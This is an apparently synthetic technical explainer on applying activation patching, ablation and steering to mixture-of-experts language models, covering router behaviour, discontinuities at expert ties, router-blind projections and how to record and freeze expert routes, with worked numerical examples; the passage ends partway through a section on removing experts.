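# Activation patching, neuron analysis and steering in dense and mixture-of-experts language models

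## The parts of dense and mixture-of-experts transformers

Activation patching, ablation and steering are methods for studying a language model by changing it while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a series of vectors for each token before it predicts the next one. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one input to the next. Researchers can overwrite an activation, delete it or add to it, and then see how the prediction changes to learn something about what that activation contributed. They can also use these changes to alter the model's behaviour on purpose. For example, adding a vector at a suitable layer can make a model refuse fewer requests.

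Most of these methods were developed on dense transformers, in which every token passes through all the weights. Many leading models now use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all MoE models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is a collection of fact sheets on new language models. Among its models released between late April and late November 2026, the largest dense one has 33 billion parameters, and all the larger ones are MoE. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how many of those models are also MoE.

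*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes interpretability research as struggling to keep pace with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, and calls MoE a promising but under-explored area. A researcher who tries a method from the dense literature on a current MoE model may have few earlier results to go by.

### The residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: attention, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both sublayers read from and add to the residual stream, a vector of d numbers at each token position. In Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, d is 4,096.

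If r is the stream at one position as it enters a layer, then the stream that leaves the layer is

r′ = r + Δ_attn + Δ_ffn

where the two Δs are the updates that the sublayers computed. Nothing overwrites the stream. A model of 32 layers therefore ends with a vector that is a sum of 65 terms: the token's initial embedding and 64 updates. The model normalises this final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

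Herbst and colleagues call this additive structure the key property behind attribution methods, since it lets a researcher split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. However, normalisation rescales the whole sum, so each contribution's effect on the logits also depends on the others, and attribution methods have to approximate this step with a linear function. Later contributions also depend on earlier ones. Layer 20 computes its update from a stream that already contains layer 10's, so removing layer 10's update will probably change layer 20's as well. Subtracting a term from the final sum therefore measures only its direct effect. To measure its indirect effects, a researcher has to intervene on the term and run the remaining layers again.

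### Feed-forward layers and neurons

A dense feed-forward layer expands its input into a wider hidden layer, then reduces it to its original size. In Mistral 7B, a dense model, the input has 4,096 numbers and the hidden layer has 14,336 units, each of which is a neuron. Mixtral's experts have the same dimensions.

Write h for the input, which is the residual stream after the layer's normalisation. In the now common SwiGLU design, neuron j takes two dot products with h and multiplies them, after passing the first through a smooth threshold:

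aⱼ = Swish(uⱼ · h) × (vⱼ · h)

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are weight vectors that belong to the neuron, and Swish(t) is t times the logistic function of t, so it is close to zero for very negative t and close to t for large positive t. The number aⱼ is the neuron's activation. The layer's output is then

FFN(h) = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ, the neuron's output vector, is a column of the last weight matrix. So a neuron's whole contribution to the stream is its activation times a fixed vector. The input determines how far the neuron pushes, and with which sign. The line along which it pushes is always the same, and this is why it makes sense to ask what a neuron "writes" without naming a prompt. With 14,336 output vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many of them must overlap, and neurons in dense models are often polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts.

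Code for these models usually calls the matrix that holds the uⱼ the "gate projection". Dense models have this matrix too, and it is unrelated to the router or the gate weights of an MoE layer.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N feed-forward networks, called experts, each with its own neurons. Attention is unchanged. The layer processes each token in the following steps.

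The router scores the experts. It is a matrix R with one row per expert, and it turns the input into N router logits:

z = Rh

The router is small. In Mixtral, it has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights in each layer, while a single expert has about 176 million. The router is also linear, so a change in h that is orthogonal to every row of R leaves all the logits unchanged. Ye and colleagues base their analysis on this property. Mixtral's R has eight rows, so its logits depend on at most eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of h.

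In top-k routing, the layer keeps the k experts with the highest logits and skips the rest. The model doesn't compute neuron activations for the skipped experts, so those activations are missing rather than zero.

The logits of the chosen experts are converted into gate weights g, usually through a softmax. Implementations differ in whether they apply the softmax before or after selecting the experts, which matters when editing the gate weights. Suppose four experts have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Mixtral selects the top two first, and a softmax over those gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one. OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the softmax to all four first, which gives the top two weights of 0.64 and 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to experts that don't run, so the total weight on the experts' output in OLMoE depends on the logits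 of experts that the token does not visit. Some newer models don't use a softmax. Tencent's 295-billion-parameter Hunyuan preview, according to Raschka, scores experts with a sigmoid and adds a bias for each expert. In DeepSeek-V3, which popularised this arrangement, the bias affects which experts the layer selects but not their gate weights, so selection scores and gate weights have to be recorded separately.

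Last, the layer runs the selected experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

The sum runs over the selected experts, and y is the update added to the residual stream. Many models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Most designs add their output to the sum without a gate weight. A shared expert is in effect a small dense feed-forward layer alongside the routed experts.

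A neuron inside an expert works as it does in a dense layer, except that its contribution is also multiplied by the expert's gate weight, gᵢ. Neuron j of expert i adds gᵢ aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ to the stream, so it can have the same activation on two tokens and still contribute differently to each if the gate weights differ. Because gate weights vary, the router's selection of an expert is weak evidence that the expert mattered. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may also output a vector near zero, and they measure its activity by the length of the vector it adds, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖.

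The sparse part of an MoE model is the feed-forward computation, which reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. The stream itself is as dense as in any other model, so the term "sparse activations", which people sometimes use for MoE models, can mislead. The stream has d numbers at each position, all of them in use, and every router, expert and attention head in later layers reads from that same vector. The k gated outputs are combined into one sum before they reach the stream, and the sum doesn't show which expert contributed what.

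Each layer has its own router and its own experts. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) notes that expert 7 in one layer has no relation to expert 7 in the next, and that the same word can take different routes in different contexts. The number of possible expert combinations in a layer grows quickly, from 28 when the router chooses 2 of 8 experts to about 1.4 trillion when it chooses 8 of 128.

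### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on another input. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The resulting drop in task performance is evidence of how much the model relied on that component.

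Steering aims to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream while it generates text, usually at one layer and with an adjustable strength. The experimenter judges the vector by the resulting text.

Patching, ablation and steering can each be applied to any component that writes to the stream, and each adds a vector to the stream. Let Δ be the update the component would have made. Patching adds Δ′ − Δ, where Δ′ is the component's update in the other run. Ablation to zero adds −Δ. Steering adds a vector v that the researcher has built beforehand. The later layers of a dense model process the altered stream with the same weights as before, but in an MoE model the change also reaches the later routers, which may send the token to different experts.

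An MoE model also has more places to intervene than a dense one. Besides the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, an experimenter can change a single expert's output, a neuron inside that expert, a gate weight or a router logit.

### The models in the studies

Most experiments on MoE models use a handful of open models that fit on a few GPUs. The table compares them with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The layer counts include any dense layers.

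| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Experts chosen per token (k) | Share of routed experts that run | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (first one dense) | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 4, built as one wide block |
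| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 93 (one dense) | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |

According to Deng, Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. The total is lower than the 56 billion its name suggests because the experts share one set of attention layers and embeddings. Mixtral does about twice as much feed-forward computation per token as Mistral 7B, since it runs two full-size experts where the dense model has one network. In names such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second figure is the active parameter count.

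Mixtral differs from the other study models in having few experts, each as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, and running a quarter of them. The later models have many small experts, so a result from Mixtral may not transfer to them. Some models also have dense layers at the bottom, which matters for experiments that sweep over all layers because those layers have no router. Both MoE models in the K2-Horizon family, from November 2026, have dense networks in their first three layers (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The family also includes dense models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it could be used to compare the two designs.

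Kimi K3 is at least about 60 times the size of any of the study models. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The model card from Kimi lists 3,072 neurons per expert. With 82,432 routed experts, the whole model has about 253 million routed neurons, and a single token uses 4.5 million of them. Ablating experts one at a time takes 256 runs over the test prompts in Mixtral and more than 82,000 in K3. Herbst and colleagues did not have enough GPU memory even for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

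K3 also differs in that its routed experts process a compressed version of each token's vector. This design comes from *LatentMoE* (2026), which uses the savings from compression for more experts and a larger k. In K3, the compressed vector has 3,584 dimensions and the stream has 7,168. The output vector of a neuron in a routed expert is therefore in the smaller space, and researchers have to map it back to full width to see what the neuron writes to the stream.

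K3 also departs from the plain sum. *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (Kimi, 2026) describes its "attention residuals", which retrieve representations selectively from earlier depths instead of accumulating them uniformly. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the details. The 93 layers form eight blocks. Before each sublayer, the model scores the current block's running sum, the stored summaries of the finished blocks and the token's embedding, at most nine vectors in all. The scores determine how much of each vector the sublayer receives. A steering vector added in block 2 would therefore reach block 6 as part of a stored summary, at a strength the model recomputes for each token and sublayer. K3.1 Pro, the version whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the same eight blocks.

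Other recent models change the residual stream in different ways. DeepSeek V4 widened the residual path, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Several models in the gallery now have four parallel streams, so "add a vector to the residual stream" doesn't specify which one. GLM-5.4, from late November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so anyone intervening at layer 30 has to specify which pass. The six smaller models in the table have none of these features, and their residual stream is a single vector and a plain sum.

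## Which assumptions of dense-model methods break when tokens are routed

Interpreting the result of patching, ablation or steering requires assumptions about how the rest of the model reacts to the added vector. The table lists five that hold in a dense transformer.

| Assumption | In an MoE model |
|---|---|
| Every sublayer adds its update to the stream | Still holds |
| A component is active in both runs | Fails for an expert that only one run selects |
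| A small enough change has a small effect | Fails where two experts nearly tie for the last place |
| An edit changes the content that a layer processes, but not the weights that process it | Fails when the edit changes the router's choice or the gate weights |
| A neuron has a value on every input | Fails on tokens that its expert doesn't receive |

### A layer small enough to work by hand

Consider an example MoE layer that has four experts and runs two of them per token. Its input is h = (1, 0.5, 2), and the rows of its router are (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (1, 0.9, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first three experts output the scalars h₃, 2h₃ and −h₃ respectively, where h₃ is the third component of the input. The fourth expert never runs in this example. The gate weights are a softmax over the logits of the two selected experts.

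A researcher now adds the vector v = (0.2, −0.2, 1). The last column shows the result of adding only the third component of v.

| | Original | With v | With (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5, 2) | (1.2, 0.3, 3) | (1, 0.5, 3) |
| Router logits | 2, 1.5, 1.45, −1 | 2.4, 0.9, 1.47, −1.2 | 2, 1.5, 1.45, −1 |
| Selected experts | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Gate weights | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.62, 0.38 |
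| Their outputs | 2, 4 | 3, −3 | 3, 6 |
| Layer output | 2.76 | 1.30 | 4.13 |
| Change | | −1.45 | +1.38 |

The vector v raises h₃ from 2 to 3. The outputs of experts 1 and 2 both increase with h₃, so the layer's output should rise, and in the last column it does. But v also lowers expert 2's logit, and expert 3, whose output has the opposite sign, replaces it. This swap makes the layer's output fall by 1.45 instead. A researcher who looked only at that drop might conclude that the layer responds negatively to h₃, even though both experts that ran on the original input respond positively.

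### Additive updates

The residual stream is still a sum when tokens are routed, so researchers can still split the final vector into direct contributions. They can also split each MoE update into the contributions of the selected experts.

The other four assumptions concern indirect effects, which depend on how later layers respond to the changed stream.

### Experts and neurons that are missing from a run

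Activation patching needs the component's update in both the source run and the run under study. Both updates always exist in a dense model, but an expert has an update only if the router selected it, and the router may select an expert in one run and not the other. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by defining the contribution of an unselected expert as zero.

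With this definition, the same formula does different things on different prompts, depending on which runs selected the expert. If both runs did, the patch replaces the expert's update. If only the source run did, the patch adds an update. If only the run under study did, the patch removes its update, and if neither did, the patch has no effect.

These cases are common. Lu and colleagues ran Mixtral on factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", once normally and once with noise added to the subject's embeddings. In layer 19, the two runs selected different pairs of experts at the last position on 70 of 128 test prompts, and on nine of those the pairs shared no expert. The expert they had chosen for patching ran in the clean pass on 83 prompts, and patching it had exactly zero effect on 54. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their chosen expert ran on 116 prompts and still had zero effect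 on 26. A weak average effect can therefore mean that an expert matters little or that it was often absent, and researchers can tell which only by counting the prompts where it was absent.

The same problem applies to neurons. Herbst and colleagues point out that neurons in dense models fire on almost all tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a neuron in one of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts has no activation on about 94% of tokens, and a neuron in one of Kimi K3's routed experts has none on about 98%.

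Ablating a neuron to its average is ambiguous when tokens are routed, because the neuron runs only on the tokens its expert receives, and the average depends on whether the other tokens are counted as zeros. Suppose a neuron in Qwen3-30B-A3B averages 0.8 on the tokens its expert receives, but 0.05 when all other tokens count as zero. Replacing its activation with 0.05 almost deletes the neuron, while replacing it with 0.8 keeps its typical contribution. Using 0.8 is closer to what dense-model studies do, since the replacement happens only on tokens where the neuron runs.

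The tokens an expert receives aren't a random sample. A neuron may seem specific to legal text only because its expert receives little else. A researcher can run the expert on tokens the router didn't send to it and record its neurons' values, but the model didn't use those values, and training adjusted the expert only on tokens the router did send.

### Jumps where experts tie

A dense transformer is a continuous function of its activations, so researchers can make an edit's effect as small as they like by shrinking the edit. In an MoE layer, this is guaranteed only while the edit doesn't change which experts are selected. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each set of selected experts. The layer is smooth inside each region, but its output jumps at the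 border between two regions, where the k-th and (k+1)-th highest router logits tie.

The size of the jump follows from the formula for the layer's output. At the tie, the outgoing expert a and the incoming expert b have equal logits, so each would receive the same gate weight g. Crossing the border replaces gEₐ(h) with gE_b(h), and the output jumps by

g(E_b(h) − Eₐ(h))

This expression doesn't include the length of the step across the border, so a smaller step doesn't give a smaller jump. In the worked example, adding v at strength s raises the output from 2.76 to 2.83 as s goes from 0 to 0.08, where experts 2 and 3 tie. Just beyond that point, the output drops to 0.59. The slope at s = 0 predicts a change of +0.91 at full strength, but the true change is −1.45. This is a problem for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients.

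Tran Huu and colleagues demonstrated such a jump in a small image classifier that runs 4 of 32 experts. As they shrank the step across the border, the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They chose an input with a large jump, so this doesn't show how often such jumps occur in language models.

A token is close to a border when the gap γ between its k-th and (k+1)-th largest logits is small. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that the selected experts stay the same if an edit changes every logit by less than γ/2. The token in the worked example has a gap of 0.05, so it was already close to a border before the edit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since logits far from the cut-off can change by more than γ/2 without altering the selection.

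Near-ties are common in real use. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs running the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, one built for generating text and the other for training. Their results differ slightly, only because they add numbers in different orders and so round differently. The first program generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, and the second processed the same tokens. Although no activations had been edited, about 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

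Most of these swaps probably have little effect, because a swap at the cut-off involves the selected expert with the smallest gate weight, which is at most 1/8 when eight weights sum to one. Ma and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the two programs' predictions differed. The divergence was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. When they forced the training program to use the experts that the generating program had selected, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing explained most of its excess over the dense model. The average divergence was small even without this change, but tokens whose probability differed more than twofold between the programs were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

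The selected experts can change even when the same prompt runs twice without an edit, so an experimenter needs to know how many change between such runs before attributing a change of experts to an edit.

### What a router can and cannot read

An edit can change which experts process a token. But because the router is linear, a researcher can work out in advance which part of the edit could affect the routing.

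Ye and colleagues do this with a singular value decomposition of the router matrix, R = UΣVᵀ. They keep the columns of V that have non-zero singular values, which form an orthonormal basis for the space that the rows of R span. The matrix P = VVᵀ projects onto that space and splits the hidden state into two orthogonal parts:

h_vis = Ph

h_blind = (I − P)h

Every row of R lies in the space that P projects onto, so RP = R. Then Rh_blind = Rh − RPh = 0, so h_blind has no effect on any router logit. The calculation needs only the router's weights, not training or data. The same projection also splits an edit into these two parts. In the worked example, the router's rows are nonzero only in the first two coordinates, so the router-visible part of v is (0.2, −0.2, 0) and the router-blind part is (0, 0, 1), the vector in the last column of the table.

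The visible part would contain only about 0.2% of a random vector's squared length in Mixtral and about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions. But steering vectors aren't random. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the dimensions where activations are largest, with a correlation of about 0.6. Simple classifiers using only the 2% of dimensions with the largest activations predicted the top-ranked expert 38 to 78% of the time. An edit with large entries in those dimensions could therefore disturb routing far more than its length suggests.

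Labzin and colleagues refine the projection by subtracting the average row of R from each row before computing the basis, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the top-k selection nor a softmax. The subtraction removes at most one dimension from the visible part. It doesn't suit routers that score experts with a sigmoid, because adding the same number to every logit changes their gate weights.

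The guarantee applies only to vectors added to h, the stream after normalisation. A router-blind vector added before normalisation changes the length of the stream, so normalisation rescales every component, including the visible ones. This multiplies all the logits by a common factor. Their order stays the same unless the router also adds a bias to each expert, but the gate weights become either more even or less even.

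A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only one layer. Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the top-ranked expert from only one part of the hidden state. They used about two million tokens in six MoE models.

| Part of the hidden state | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
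| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The blind part can't influence the choice of expert in its own layer, yet it predicts that choice 67% of the time because the two parts of h are correlated. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe found. The right-hand column, which matters more for interventions, suggests that much of the information that will determine the next layer's experts is in the part that the current router ignores. An edit that doesn't change which experts layer 20 selects may therefore still change which ones layer 21 selects. For this reason, *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which removes the router-visible part of steering vectors, also adds a correction at selected later layers.

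The visible part persists across layers more than Ye and colleagues' description suggests. They call it a control signal that rotates from layer to layer, and they treat the whole sequence of experts as the unit that carries meaning. But an accuracy of 35% is far above the 1 to 3% expected from random guessing among 32 to 128 experts. Labzin and colleagues also found that much of the apparent rotation comes from each layer having its own coordinate system. After they aligned these systems, a single linear map shared by all layers explained 39 to 71% of the variance in the next layer's visible part.

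Even an edit that targets one concept can change which experts the router selects by affecting another concept. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. In one layer each of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups of meaning on average, compared with about 17 for random features, so each expert has only a loose theme.

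### Separating new experts from new content

The projection shows which part of an edit can affect routing. It doesn't show how much of an observed change in output came from routing. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, derive a second decomposition for this purpose. Write g and h for the gate weights and input in one run, and g′ and h′ for those in another, with a gate weight of zero for every unselected expert. The routed output changes by

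Δy = Σᵢ g′ᵢEᵢ(h′) − Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(h)

Adding and subtracting Σᵢ g′ᵢEᵢ(h) splits this into Δy = A + B, where

A = Σᵢ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ)Eᵢ(h)

B = Σᵢ g′ᵢ(Eᵢ(h′) − Eᵢ(h))

A is the effect of sending the old content through the new gates. B is the effect of the shift in content under the new gates, and it is the only one of the two that has a counterpart in a dense model. For the vector v in the worked example:

A = (0.717 − 0.622) × 2 + (0 − 0.378) × 4 + (0.283 − 0) × (−2) ≈ −1.89

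B = 0.717 × (3 − 2) + 0.283 × (−3 + 2) ≈ +0.43

The total is −1.45, as before. Note that A includes expert 3's output on the original input, −2, which the original run never computed.

The split isn't unique. Adding and subtracting Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(h′) instead gives a routing term A′ that uses the new content and a content term B′ that uses the old gates. In the example, A′ is −2.83 and B′ is +1.38. A fixed-routing experiment measures B′, so its result isn't directly comparable with B.

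In this example, B′ also equals the effect of the router-blind part of v, because the experts ignore h₁ and h₂. Real experts process all of h, so the router-visible part of an edit changes the experts' outputs as well as which experts are chosen.

Caruzzo and colleagues found that the choice of split hardly changed the length of the routing term in their models but did change its direction. The median length of A′ was 96 to 99% that of A, while the difference between the two vectors was 36 to 65% as long as A.

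### How large the routing term is

Caruzzo and colleagues measured A in seven models on 200 medical questions from PubMedQA and 200 mathematics questions from GSM8K. They ran each question once on its own and once with a worked demonstration in the prompt. They report the length of A relative to the output of the MoE layer (the routing factor) and relative to the residual stream that enters the layer (the exposure). In each cell, the first figure is for PubMedQA and the second is for GSM8K.

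| Model | Routing factor | Layer output relative to stream | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.133 / 0.139 | 0.174 / 0.178 | 0.019 / 0.021 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.094 / 0.110 | 0.271 / 0.283 | 0.022 / 0.028 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.106 / 0.110 | 0.246 / 0.262 | 0.023 / 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.090 / 0.102 | 0.356 / 0.364 | 0.027 / 0.033 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.085 / 0.102 | 0.464 / 0.500 | 0.036 / 0.048 |
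| Gravity-16B-A3B | 0.098 / 0.108 | 0.470 / 0.511 | 0.044 / 0.053 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.124 / 0.122 | 0.481 / 0.515 | 0.056 / 0.061 |

The routing factor ranges from 0.085 to 0.139. In the worked example, A is 68% as long as the original output, so the example is far more extreme than the average case in these models. B was 1.6 to 4.1 times as long as A in all seven models.

Exposure varies more, from 0.019 to 0.061, and mostly follows the size of the layer's output relative to the stream. For a single token in a single layer, exposure is the routing factor times that ratio. The amount by which routing changes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the change later layers receive. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has the highest routing factor of the seven models and the lowest exposure.

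The range of routing factors doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has the same number of experts as the 30B model, reached 0.188 and 0.200, although its exposure was only 0.030. A model that hobbyists assembled from four separately trained dense models had routing factors of 0.014 and 0.011. Its experts descend from the same base model, and Caruzzo and colleagues think they are so similar that swapping them changes little.

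Shared experts seem to limit the routing term. Caruzzo and colleagues scaled down the shared experts' output in two models. Removing it entirely raised exposure from 0.024 to 0.040 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 0.040 to 0.077 in Gravity. These figures compare A with the stream that leaves the layer, so they differ slightly from those in the table. Most of the rise came from A growing longer, because the two runs' expert selections overlapped less. Removing a shared expert can therefore change the behaviour of the routed ones, which complicates any ablation of it.

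### Whether the routing term changes the model's predictions

A vector that is 2 to 6% as long as the stream could still matter if it points in an important direction. Caruzzo and colleagues tested this by adding the recorded A at every MoE layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed the model's most likely next token in 3.1 to 4.0% of cases, which is 40 to 45% as often as the demonstration did. Random vectors of the same length produced 58 to 74% as many changes as A, so almost any disturbance of that size would have produced most of A's effect.

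B's advantage over random vectors of its own length was 5.6-fold to 80-fold, against 1.54-fold to 2.05-fold for A. The demonstration seems to have worked mainly through the content the experts processed, and only slightly through the choice of experts. Exposure did not reliably predict which of the three models would change its predictions most, so low exposure doesn't show that routing had no effect on behaviour.

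Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, found something similar by editing the routers directly. They asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct, and swapped the router logits of all layers between a correct and a faulty solution to the same problem. In all nine models, the judgement moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the logits, and by more than random changes of the same size could explain.

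That could happen even if the logits carried no information about correctness. An edit that only makes a model less confident moves both judgements towards the middle, and so towards each other. Du and colleagues therefore kept one solution fixed and inserted activations from a different problem, first from its correct solution and then from its faulty one. When they inserted router logits from all layers, the faulty source pushed the judgement further towards "incorrect" than the correct source did in only one model, gpt-oss-20b. It did so in five models when they inserted the output of a single MoE layer, and in eight when they inserted the residual stream at a single layer.

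Probes could still predict correctness from the router logits in all eight models where the researchers tried them, but changing the routing mostly failed to transfer this information.

Both studies compare runs on ordinary text and measure only the model's next prediction. A steering vector can push the residual stream further than any prompt does, and the experimenter adds it again at every generated token. The small exposures in the table are therefore not an upper limit on how much steering can change routing.

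## Recording, freezing and replaying expert routes

Anyone editing an MoE model has to decide whether to let the routers respond to the edit, because this changes what the experiment measures. Freezing the routes requires recording them from an unedited run, and the record must match what the model actually computed.

### What to record

For each token and MoE layer under study, the experimenter needs to record the layer's input, the router logits, the indices of the selected experts, the gate weights and the output of each selected expert. The logits also give the gap between the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one.

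Copying the gate weights from the running model is safer than recomputing them from the logits. In the Allen Institute's training library, OLMo-core, one setting controls whether the gate weights are normalised, and another adds a bias to the scores that determine selection (*Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router*). In the earlier four-expert example, assuming Mixtral's convention for OLMoE would overestimate the layer's output by 14%.

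Routes take up little space. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning of language models that stores each selected expert's index as a 32-bit integer. This takes about 60 MB for a sequence of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and k = 8. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert outputs for a single token take up 1.6 MB (48 layers × 8 experts × 2,048 two-byte numbers), about a thousand times as much as its expert indices. For long texts, it is more practical to save the layer inputs and recompute the expert outputs where they matter.

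The record should also include the exact token IDs, because converting a conversation to text and tokenising it again can give different tokens, which no longer match the recorded routes. Routes can also be missing because of prefix caching, in which an inference program keeps the attention keys and values of a prompt it has already processed. If the prompt is repeated, it doesn't pass through the layers and their routers again, so a recording of the second run will lack the prompt's routes unless the program stored them with the cache, as Ma and colleagues propose.

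### The reconstruction check

The recorded parts should add up to the layer's real output. For a single run, the relative error is

‖y − Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(h) − S(h)‖ / ‖y‖

where S(h) is the output of any shared experts. Caruzzo and colleagues use a stricter version for pairs of runs. They add the routing and content terms of their decomposition, compare the sum with the observed change in the routed output, and require an error below 2% of the length of that change. If the change is a quarter as long as the output, 2% of it is only 0.5% of the output.

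All seven main models passed. A quantised checkpoint, which stores its weights in fewer bits, had an error of 1.06 and was excluded. Assuming no change between runs would have given an error of 1.00, so the recorded parts explained the difference less well than that assumption. A quantised model may still write good text, so reading its outputs would not reveal this problem.

The form of the error helps identify its cause. If the reconstructed vector has the right direction but the wrong length, the gate convention is probably wrong. If the check fails only on scattered tokens, the recording and the recomputation may have used different experts.

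For speed, many programs run the selected experts in a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that typically returns only their gated sum. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, part of the documentation for the VeOmni training library, describes patching Qwen3's MoE code to call such a routine. Researchers usually read activations with hooks, functions that they attach to a component of the model, but with these kernels hooks can capture only the gated sum. Researchers can still recompute the individual expert outputs by taking each expert's weights out of the stacked weight tensor and running the expert on the saved input in ordinary code. They then need the reconstruction check because the outputs they study are recomputed.

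### Fixed and free routing

Under free routing, the routers after the edit choose experts as usual, so the result is the edit's effect on the model in normal use. Under fixed routing, every later layer uses the experts and gate weights from the unedited run, so the result is the effect the edit has by changing what the experts process. Subtracting the fixed-routing effect from the free-routing effect gives the part that passed through changed routes.

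An experimenter can also do the reverse and force the edited run's routes onto an otherwise unedited run. This measures the effect of the new routes on the old content, which may differ from the result of the subtraction, just as the routing terms A and A′ differ.

"Fixed routing" can also be looser than this. In their replay method, Ma and colleagues hold the selected experts fixed but compute the gate weights from the current logits, because the router needs a gradient during training. The worked example from the previous section, in which the vector v pushed expert 2 out in favour of expert 3, shows how much this matters:

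| Routing during the edit | Experts | Gate weights | Change in layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and gate weights fixed | 1 and 2 | 0.62, 0.38 | +1.38 |
| Only experts fixed | 1 and 2 | 0.82, 0.18 | +0.79 |
| Free | 1 and 3 | 0.72, 0.28 | −1.45 |

A description of an experiment should therefore state whether the gate weights were fixed too, and in which layers and at which token positions. Freezing the router in the edited layer does not stop routers in later layers from responding to the edit.

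Fixed routing has two limitations. After a large edit, the recorded experts may receive inputs that the router would never have sent them, so the model can behave in ways it never does in normal use. Fixed routing also requires the same text in both runs. Once a steered model generates a different token from the unsteered one, there are no recorded routes for the tokens that follow. This makes fixed routing much harder to apply to open-ended generation than to experiments that measure predictions on a given text.

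### Removing an expert

Removing an expert removes its term from the sum, and an experimenter can handle the missing term in several ways. As an example, we can reuse the four earlier logits, 2, 1, 0 and −1, with k = 2 and Mixtral's gate convention. In this example, experts 1, 2 and 3 would output 4, 2 and 8, and the experimenter removes expert 1.

| Treatment | Gate weights | Layer output | Change |
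|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.73 on expert 1, 0.27 on expert 2 | 3.46 | |
| Removed, other gate weight unchanged | 0.27 on expert 2 | 0.54 | −2.92 |
| Removed, remaining gate weight renormalised | 1 on expert 2 | 2.00 | −1.46 |
| Removed, next expert admitted | 0.73 on expert 2, 0.27 on expert 3 | 3.61 | +0.15 |

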